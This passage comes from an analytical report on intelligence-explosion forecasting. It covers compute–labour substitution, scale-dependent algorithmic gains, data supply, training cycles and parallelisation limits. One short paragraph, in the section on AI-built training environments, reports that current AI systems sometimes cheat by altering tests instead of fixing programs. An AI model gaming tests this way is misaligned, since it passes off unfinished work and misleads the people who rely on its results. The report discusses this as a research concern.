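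When σ is 1, effort has no ceiling, but doubling the number of researchers less than doubles it. If labour and compute have equal weights, effort rises by a factor of √2, so the returns to research count for half as much and r has to exceed 2. Few of the earlier estimates are that high. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.94, or to 0.63 if labour had a weight of a third.

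Forethought calls the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if σ is 1. That seems too strong, because its own range for r with fixed hardware, which already includes an equivalent halving, spans values above and below 1.

### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly from the decisions of AI companies. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by shifting strongly towards chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

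ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and p is the price of compute. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with 27 yearly observations in total. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which the research input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. This number is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used for training. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier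 experiments.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages stay the same, the price of computation falls tenfold, the largest training run grows a thousandfold, and each researcher ends up with 500 times as much compute.

| | Measured in computation | Measured in near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | Falls 10-fold | Rises 100-fold |
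| Amount per researcher | Rises 500-fold | Halves |
| Implied σ | 2.7 | 0.15 |

In the first column, the company bought far more of something that had become cheaper. In the second, it hardly cut back on something that had become a hundred times as expensive, as it would if it had no good alternative.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each version. The first relies on better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, which went from strong substitution to almost none.

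The data are too weak to settle the matter. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The largest gap is in the data on research compute, where Whitfill and Wu applied a single ratio to every company in every year. The ratio came from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs that year.

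The assumption of a constant ratio is most damaging to the second version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the estimate of σ depends only on how headcounts moved with relative prices. If the one-third rule is wrong, adding training compute could have changed the estimate even if the first version were correct.

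Readers of an early draft raised further problems. One calculated that the method implied OpenAI had spent roughly $30 million on research compute over a period when it had spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied that such an error leaves σ unchanged as long as it is unrelated to relative prices. That is true, but it is hard to check whether the error meets this condition. Another reader doubted that the companies minimise costs in the way the method requires. By his rough figures, the ratio of their spending on researchers to their spending on chips differed from the model's prediction by a factor of nine. A fast-growing company may be unable to hire as many good researchers as it wants at the going wage, in which case its spending reflects the hires it could make rather than the mix it would have preferred.

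### Whether experiments must grow with the frontier

The choice between the two versions matters because better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train a test model of a given ability with half the compute and so run twice as many tests. Both inputs then grow in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output whatever σ is, so the condition for acceleration goes back to r > 1, and even a σ of zero wouldn't prevent an explosion.

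This way around the compute limit fails if useful experiments must grow in scale with the largest models. Suppose a company needs tests that each use 1 per cent of the compute of its largest training run, and has enough experimental compute for 100 of them. It then doubles the efficiency of its software and trains a better model on the same chips. A test at 1 per cent of that scale uses as much compute as before, so the company can still run only 100. It could instead stop training more capable models for a while and work on making its existing ones run on less compute. The number of AI workers might then grow explosively before their ability improved.

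Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments can't be the main constraint. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Progress in algorithms didn't slow, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

Companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which might have made up for the missing experiments. Suppose that near-frontier experiments fell fivefold while research staff grew a hundredfold, or about 2.5-fold a year for five years. In a CES function with a σ of 0.71 and equal weights, research effort would have ended about 7 per cent lower than it began. Since efficiency kept improving at a roughly constant rate, this would mean that ideas had not become any harder to find. Few people on either side believe that, so the historical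 argument is fairly strong against combining a low σ with a need for near-frontier experiments.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute needed to develop each one. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute needed doubled each year. Compute for the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Over five years, that is roughly 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold growth, compared with 32-fold for these innovations, so the experiments became much smaller relative to the largest runs.

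Barnett's result therefore falls between the two versions. It may understate the need for compute, because it covers only innovations that ended up in successful models and omits the ideas that failed. If the requirement kept doubling while the stock of chips stayed fixed, a company could develop only half as many such innovations each year as the year before. But researchers may have run larger experiments partly because they had more compute available. If so, the requirement might stop growing when the supply does.

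Small experiments are also useful only if they predict what happens in large ones, and some algorithms help only in large training runs. AI researchers might become better than people at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu leave out this possibility by treating the benefit of extrapolation as fixed.

### What each side must assume

The objection holds only if σ is clearly below 1 for a workforce far larger than any company has ever had. Useful experiments must also keep requiring a lot of compute as software improves, because otherwise a low σ would not hold back research. Finally, the limit on research speed must be low, since a company that could speed up its research a thousandfold before reaching it would already have had an intelligence explosion.

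People who expect an explosion must assume either that labour can replace compute almost without limit, or that small experiments that need less and less compute can guide the development of much larger models. Forethought adds that only one route has to work. If architecture research needs too many chips, for example, AI systems might still improve themselves through better scaffolding or better training data. But each route would need high enough returns on its own, and past estimates of r mostly come from periods when companies could pursue all of them at once.

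Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year, without more hardware. He argues that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, a shortage of compute would make little difference in the early stages, when AI has multiplied research labour by 10 to 1,000. The CES function suggests a larger effect, since 1,000 times the labour raises the pace 32-fold when ρ is 0 and 10-fold when it is −0.2.

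The effect on a 100,000-fold gain is much greater. Suppose that efficiency doubles every six months before automation, ρ is −0.2, λ is 1 and the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall. Even with unlimited labour from the first day, the gain would take about 400 years if r is 1.2, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stays at its ceiling of 32. If r is 3.6, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, it would take almost two years. An explosion of the size Davidson has in mind therefore depends on a ρ very close to zero, or on experiments that need less compute as software improves.

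Recent progress is a poor test of these assumptions. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. With compute growing that fast, a shortage of chips for experiments might not have shown up even if σ is low.

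## Training compute and data

Chips also limit progress when a company trains its final model. Some algorithms save little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If most advances are like that, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could find better algorithms but gain little from them. Data may also limit progress, because much of what counts as software progress seems to have come from better training data.

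### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale tests explained less than a tenfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold. To look for the rest, they compared designs at several sizes. They trained LSTMs, a leading type of language model before 2017, and Transformers, which replaced LSTMs and are now used in nearly all language models. They tested an early Transformer and a modern one with later refinements. The largest model had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards.

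For each design, they measured how fast prediction error fell as training compute rose, excluding the error that no model could avoid because text is partly unpredictable. Their fitted curves show that ten times the compute cuts an LSTM's error by about 14 per cent and a modern Transformer's by about 19 per cent. This difference compounds, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The early Transformer improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, so the later refinements gave a small gain that hardly changed with scale.

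They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, their figure for the scale of training in 2023. They also estimated the gain from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

| Advance | Gain at the scale of 2023 | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 1.9 |
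| Other advances they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 |

The gains in the first two rows, which make up 88 per cent of the doublings, depend on scale. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations the total gain was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain over ten years from chips that doubled in performance every two years.

The exact totals are uncertain. The largest experiments used around 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the 2023 figures extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also put much less work into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, which could exaggerate the difference. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the slopes, the two scale-dependent advances still accounted for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues may also have understated the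 role of scale, because they counted "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies that put the gain at 7-fold or 20-fold in large runs and found that it grows with compute.

These results undermine the usual definition of effective compute as physical compute multiplied by efficiency. That definition makes sense only if an algorithm saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this assumption when they took 6.5, their figure for the effect of efficiency on capability, from studies of training compute. They acknowledge that if progress favours large runs, those studies identify only the effect of compute.

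Whether there is any measured progress at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that get larger over time without any new discoveries. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63 per cent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

For a software-driven explosion, the relevant rate of efficiency improvement is the rate at fixed compute. Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of the results, estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months as training runs grew, but about every 13 months at a fixed 10<sup>18</sup> operations. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, using the slower rate lowers the estimated returns to research from about 1.1 to 0.6. The Transformer accounts for almost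 all of the improvement at fixed compute.

### When better algorithms stop helping

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme model of the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the available algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. An algorithm of quality 500 needs 500 units of compute to give its full benefit. The table holds T at 100.

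| Quality of algorithms (A) | Usual model, A × T | Extreme model, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The two models give the same capability until A reaches 100. After that, capability in the extreme model stays at T² even if algorithms improve. The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency drops from 1 to 0, which stops the feedback loop no matter how high the returns to research are.

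The surplus algorithms would become useful once the company bought more chips. With A at 1,000, doubling T from 100 to 200 quadruples capability, from 10,000 to 40,000. If a software explosion stalled for lack of training compute, the next hardware expansion could therefore be unusually productive.

Under the same model, the historical record could be misleading. Researchers usually infer A by dividing capability by training compute. If A has always been larger than T, this calculation gives T instead. Fourfold yearly growth in compute would then look like fourfold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and this apparent progress would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

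Real algorithms probably lie somewhere between the two columns. An explosion would also start with far more chips than any of these experiments used, and with the Transformer's gains already made. The important question is how many undiscovered algorithms would help at that scale, and past gains in small models are only indirect evidence of this.

### Algorithms suited to growing compute

Cunningham and colleagues offer a counterargument to their own model, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount, and they couldn't have tested methods that needed more compute than anyone had. Academic groups with few chips already work on making better use of small runs. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on fixed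 chips, research might shift towards such methods, which economists would call "directed technical change".

The reply gives a good reason not to assume that past trends would continue unchanged if compute were fixed, but it doesn't show that the alternative algorithms exist. Companies also sell small, cheap models, so they have had some incentive to look for such algorithms. The modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale are some evidence against the reply, although their study stops in 2023.

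Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely if it starts later. Each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms useful, so an explosion that began when training runs used 10<sup>32</sup> operations might have many more algorithms to find than one that began at 10<sup>27</sup>. These algorithms might also be easier to notice, since a method with a hundredfold advantage will look good even in a poor implementation.

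Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining, but some recent gains, such as those from GPT-4o to o3, came from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought cites work in which the performance of small models levelled off far below that of larger ones, but it found no study that measures how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

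### Better algorithms or better data

"Algorithmic progress" usually means whatever improvement remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so it includes better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data explain most of the recent gains. His main example is that the open model Qwen3 performs far better than the older open model Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training set-up. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, and may well know more about obscure subjects that nobody tests. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions chosen to teach the skills that people test.

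Millidge also points to companies' spending on data. They pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they commission training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent can practise. Some of these environments closely copy websites such as Airbnb and Amazon. He considers this spending a reason to expect slower progress, because a system that needs so much tailored material still lacks a general ability to learn.

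He offered little hard evidence and described his case as "theoretically just vibes", but he proposed testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data, using the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment much like this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to 10<sup>19</sup> operations. They scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

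| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain in compute efficiency | Average yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× |

Data mattered more at this scale. The two gains overlap, since multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement but making both changes gave about 15-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes to the model itself. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the changes together gave 7.9-fold. A forecast that multiplies the benefits of many separate discoveries will therefore tend to be too high.

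The balance could be different in large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models have to be selective about what they learn, while large ones have room for almost anything. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but did harm at high compute, where no filtering at all worked best. Many changes to model design were valuable because they let training run reliably on huge numbers of chips, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. Results also depend on the choice of test. A dataset called the Pile did worse than the data that preceded it, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code helped little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

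Others argue that algorithmic progress reduces the need for data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2024) for the view that most algorithmic progress in language models is "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets a model learn as much from less text. If so, a shortage of text need not stop progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found, by contrast, that advances in that field mostly saved compute rather than data.

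For language, the two sides may partly be describing the same gains. A model trained on cleaner text needs fewer words to reach a given level, and a statistical analysis that includes only the number of words will count that saving as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI warned that the 2024 analysis could not reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations. The distinction matters for forecasting because an algorithm that learns from less text would help with any data, whereas there is a limit to how much companies can improve the same web pages by cleaning them.

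### The supply of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than would be best for performance alone, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The paper projected that fivefold overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2027 and hundredfold overtraining by 2025.

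Patel and Han say that frontier models are now overtrained by up to a hundredfold, yet progress has not stopped. The projection concerned public text, and companies have added other material. Chan and colleagues nevertheless expect that after 2028 internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

Those dates assume that training runs keep growing. If the stock of chips is fixed, the need for text depends on the kind of software progress. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and text should grow in equal proportion. If a new algorithm cut the compute needed for each step of training by a factor of 100, the same chips could train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. A company that had been using 30 trillion tokens would then want 300 trillion, the whole estimated stock. An algorithm that learned more from each token would instead reduce the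 need for text. An intelligence explosion driven mainly by compute-saving algorithms could therefore run short of text even with no new chips.

Repeating the same text in training helps only up to a point. Patel and Han note that a company that filters its data heavily has to train on what remains dozens of times, which works less well than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

### Answers that a computer can check

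Models can also produce their own training material, known as synthetic data. The most successful method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, starts with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the computer marks them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This method requires problems and computing power instead of more human writing.

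It also removes the difficulty that people may be unable to provide examples of skills they don't have. Checking an answer doesn't require knowing how to solve the problem. A computer can instantly multiply two large prime numbers, and the model then has the much harder task of finding them from the product.

A model must sometimes succeed to learn from reinforcement learning. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 1,000 attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly give it none. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning began to work well partly because earlier training had made models good enough to get some reward from the start. A fixed stock of chips limits the number of attempts, so compute also limits this source of data.

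Mathematics and coding suit the method because checking answers is quick and cheap. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect advances to depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. If checking a program takes a minute and testing a compound on living cells takes two weeks, a model could make about 20,000 consecutive attempts at the program before getting the result of one cell test. Running many cell tests at once would help, but each needs materials and laboratory space. Results also vary by chance, so the laboratory may have to repeat a test several times to get a reliable signal.

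AI research is closer to coding than to biology, since agents can change a training method and measure whether the model improves. A shortage of biology data would therefore not stop the feedback loop, though it could limit the acceleration to work whose results can be checked.

### Training environments made by AI

If people have to build every new set of problems, the acceleration depends on ever more human effort and isn't self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could do some of this work. They regard better filtering of web text as a one-off gain but expect material for later training to be easier to expand and automate. Coding again looks the most promising. An AI system could introduce a fault into a working program, ask another model to repair it, and check the repair with the program's original tests.

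Automated researchers may also be able to select existing data better. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in pretraining data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. If large models respond differently to filtering than small ones, however, some of these experiments would have to use large models.

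Evidence from 2026 shows AI doing more of the work around training. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI uses agents in training and evaluating new models. Neither fact shows how many useful environments AI designed by itself. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates even of what companies spend on data.

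METR's poor results with AI-designed tests are discouraging because designing a test is much like designing a training environment. Both need a task that is neither trivial nor impossible, and a way of marking it that a model can't cheat. The second requirement matters because, as Chan and colleagues note, current systems sometimes cheat on tasks. If a model can pass by altering the test instead of fixing the program, training will reward it for cheating, and adding more environments with the same flaw will make the problem worse.

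## Time, training cycles and the limits of parallel research

Even a company with enough chips and data has to wait for results. A training run can last three months or more, and researchers often need the outcome of one experiment before they can choose the next. Thinking faster doesn't shorten these waits. To an AI researcher that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, a week-long experiment would seem to take almost a year. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as one possible bottleneck.

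Fast thinking may still speed up research a lot. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with the same total compute as an ordinary AI company but a fifth of the staff, who also work 50 times more slowly, so each does about a week's work in a year. If this company would make much less progress than an ordinary one, then by the same reasoning a company with a vast staff of fast AI researchers should make much more. The comparison isn't quite symmetrical, because the fast staff might spend most of their time waiting for experiments, while the slow staff would get results almost at once by their standards.

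### Continuous growth and growth in steps

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so every gain in efficiency enlarges the AI workforce as soon as it is discovered. Ord argues that this assumption makes infinite growth look easier to reach than it is.

He starts from the equation

dA/dt = kA<sup>m</sup>

Ord writes the exponent m as r, but this report uses r for the returns to research. When AI systems do all the research, m equals 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. Growth is exponential if m is 1. If m is even slightly larger, A reaches infinity at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth.

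Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity in a finite time. If A grows at the rate f(A), the time it takes to go from its starting level A<sub>0</sub> to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. For f(A) = A² and a start of 1, the integral is 1, so A reaches infinity after one unit of time. For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, so A never reaches infinity, but its proportional growth rate, log A, keeps rising and A grows as a double exponential. Ord suggests that this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they benefit slightly from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same equation because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

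In continuous models, such growth occurs only in a narrow range between exponential and singular growth. It becomes the normal kind of acceleration once a model includes the steps in the feedback loop. Ord compares these steps to the howl of a microphone placed near its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are so short that a continuous equation describes them well enough. In AI research the steps can last months, so Ord uses an equation that moves from one to the next:

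A<sub>n+1</sub> = A<sub>n</sub> + f(A<sub>n</sub>)

Here n is the number of times the loop has run. With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Every value in this sequence is finite, whereas the continuous version of the same equation reaches infinity by the end of the first step.

### How quickly the cycles must shorten

Whether A can reach infinity by some date therefore depends on how long the steps take. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to those it causes. In AI research, the generation time T<sub>n</sub> is the time the nth trip round the loop takes. His theorem gives two conditions for singular growth, both of which must hold:

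- The generation times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level.

If the generation times have a finite total, infinitely many trips finish by a fixed date, and by then capability has passed every level, unless it has an upper bound. If the total is infinite, only finitely many trips finish by any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite.

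Enormous gains per cycle can't make up for cycles that shorten too slowly. The table shows four ways a three-month cycle might change.

| Length of the nth cycle | First four cycles, in months | Total for infinitely many cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 3, 3, 3, 3 | No limit |
| 3 months divided by n | 3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 | No limit |
| 10 per cent shorter each time | 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.2 | 30 months |
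| 3 months divided by n² | 3, 0.75, 0.33, 0.19 | 4.9 months |

In the first two rows, A can grow far faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in finite time. In the last two, it does so even if each cycle adds only a fixed amount to A.

A shrinking doubling time is also not enough to make efficiency infinite in a finite time. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and efficiency doubles once in the first cycle, twice in the second and four times in the third. The doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5 and then 0.75. If the pattern continues, it will keep falling towards zero, but efficiency will remain finite at any given date because each cycle still takes three months.

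### Solomonoff's series, with and without a floor

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a simple model of shrinking cycles in 1985. He started from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing speed, and supposed that AI systems running on those computers did the work needed for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on:

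2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if the machines don't double in speed each generation. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the steps take 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the steps take 2, 1, 0.67, 0.5 years and so on, and their total grows without limit.

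Both models concerned hardware, where new generations of chips have required increasing amounts of labour and money. The arithmetic is the same for software if each new model shortens the training of the next. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that any useful cycle could become arbitrarily short. In the next table, doubling times shrink as in Solomonoff's series until they reach a minimum, then stay constant.

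| Shortest possible step | Doublings after 3.5 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Infinitely many | – |
| One week | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| One month | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Three months | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The floor makes no difference for the first three and a half years, so nobody could infer its level from growth during that period. Once the steps reach the floor, growth becomes exponential, but it may still be extremely fast. Four doublings a year is 16-fold growth, and twelve is about 4,000-fold. A floor therefore prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time but still allows years of progress in months. In discussing safety, Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

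### Ord's phases

Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. When the cycles can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the possible improvements start to run out and the curve levels off.

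This account assumes that each trip round the loop multiplies capability by the same factor. Jones's equation gives a different answer for most values of r. Imagine a company that replaces its AI workforce every three months and can't improve it in between. Solving the equation over one cycle, with λ equal to 1, efficiency starting at 1 and a doubling in the first cycle, gives

A<sub>n+1</sub><sup>β</sup> = A<sub>n</sub><sup>β</sup> + (2<sup>β</sup> − 1)A<sub>n</sub>

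| r | Growth in efficiency in each of the first five cycles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2×, 2.5×, 3.7×, 7.8×, 36× |
| 1.2 | 2×, 2.13×, 2.29×, 2.50×, 2.76× |
| 1 | 2×, 2×, 2×, 2×, 2× |
| 0.8 | 2×, 1.85×, 1.74×, 1.65×, 1.57× |

Progress follows Ord's steady exponential only when r is 1. When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even though every cycle takes three months, because each new workforce is so much larger than the last. Fixed cycles therefore don't change the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, although they make infinite growth impossible. But in the top row, the fifth workforce is 146 times as large as the first, and the equation assumes that it does 146 times as much research in the same three months.

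### Why early measurements can't settle the question

Both conditions in Ord's theorem concern the whole future path, and faster growth later can offset slow growth at one stage. Measurements over a limited range can therefore neither confirm nor rule out singular growth, unless the modeller already knows the form of the equation.

The table of cycle lengths shows how misleading the first few cycles can be. The pattern that starts with cycles of 3, 2.7, 2.4 and 2.2 months leads to a singularity. The one that starts with 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 months does not, although a company following it would look much closer to a singularity in those first cycles. Its cycles remain the shorter of the two until the 35th.

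A rising growth rate also does not by itself imply infinite growth in finite time. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In the usual economic models, any such acceleration leads to infinity in finite time. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with t in months, which is finite at every date.

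Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also consider how the elasticity is changing and how much shorter the cycles could get. The question of cycle length seems more useful for forecasting the next few years, because engineers can study what makes a training run slow, whereas no measurement could establish what happens after infinitely many cycles. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

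### Retraining from scratch

Training a new model from scratch is among the slowest steps in the software loop. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concludes that retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent one.

His main reason is that a company can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, the company would normally train a more capable model in the same time. It could instead train a model as capable as the previous one with half the compute, which would take half as long on the same chips.

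Davidson's central assumption is that, after full automation, software must double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. That corresponds to an r of 1.25 if λ is 1. To make the whole loop twice as fast, the company must also halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one doubling would otherwise be enough to double the pace, the company would need two.

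This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, runs may still take months when research is already ten times as fast. Davidson modelled this case in a spreadsheet, in which half of the chips search for better algorithms and the other half continually retrain the AI. The table gives the time from full automation until the AI's capability reaches infinity in the spreadsheet.

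| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | Starting from a 100-day training run | Starting from a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take more than three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and at least twice as long if it lasted 30. Most of the delay comes at the beginning, when new training adds little to the training the model has already had. If the first run lasted 100 days, the total effective compute used to train the model rises only 1.6-fold in the explosion's first 60 days.

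The spreadsheet probably understates the delay, because it assumes that an existing model is trained further instead of a new one being trained from scratch. This assumption also makes improvement continuous instead of stepwise, which is why capability can reach infinity. By Ord's theorem, it couldn't if each new model needed a separate training run with some minimum length.

Training runs probably have a minimum duration, because training adjusts a model's parameters in a long series of updates, each of which depends on the one before. A run with 500,000 updates that each took at least one second would take at least about six days, however many chips the company used. Davidson assumes that companies can keep shortening training by spreading it across their chips, but accepts that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they can't.

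Improvements to an existing model, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and more efficient ways of running it, can take effect while the next model is still being trained. Davidson's estimates of the delay from retraining leave out these gains, but he thinks they could allow a very fast explosion without any retraining from scratch. Ord is more doubtful about the fastest loops. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffolding might complete a cycle in seconds, but he expects it would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same.

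Training after pretraining lies between these extremes. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 suggest that a company can improve its models a great deal without better pretraining. But reinforcement learning also takes time, so relying on it would shorten the training cycle without eliminating it.

### When more researchers stop helping

Jones's equation allows for some waste when many researchers work at once, through the stepping-on-toes exponent λ. For a fixed r, λ affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down but not the threshold, because each doubling of efficiency takes

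2<sup>λ(1/r − 1)</sup>

times as long as the one before. If r is 2, this factor is 0.71 when λ is 1 and 0.84 when λ is 0.5. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings then take about 20 months in the first case and 31 in the second.

But λ sets no limit on how fast a large enough workforce can make progress. With λ at 0.5, a company that now needs six months to double its efficiency could do it in ten minutes by hiring about 700 million times as many researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, finds this kind of prediction implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the project, they can't double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find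 improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Ordinary production is less subject to this limit. A company with twice the workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. But if two research teams do the same work, they make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers are useful only if someone can divide the work into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

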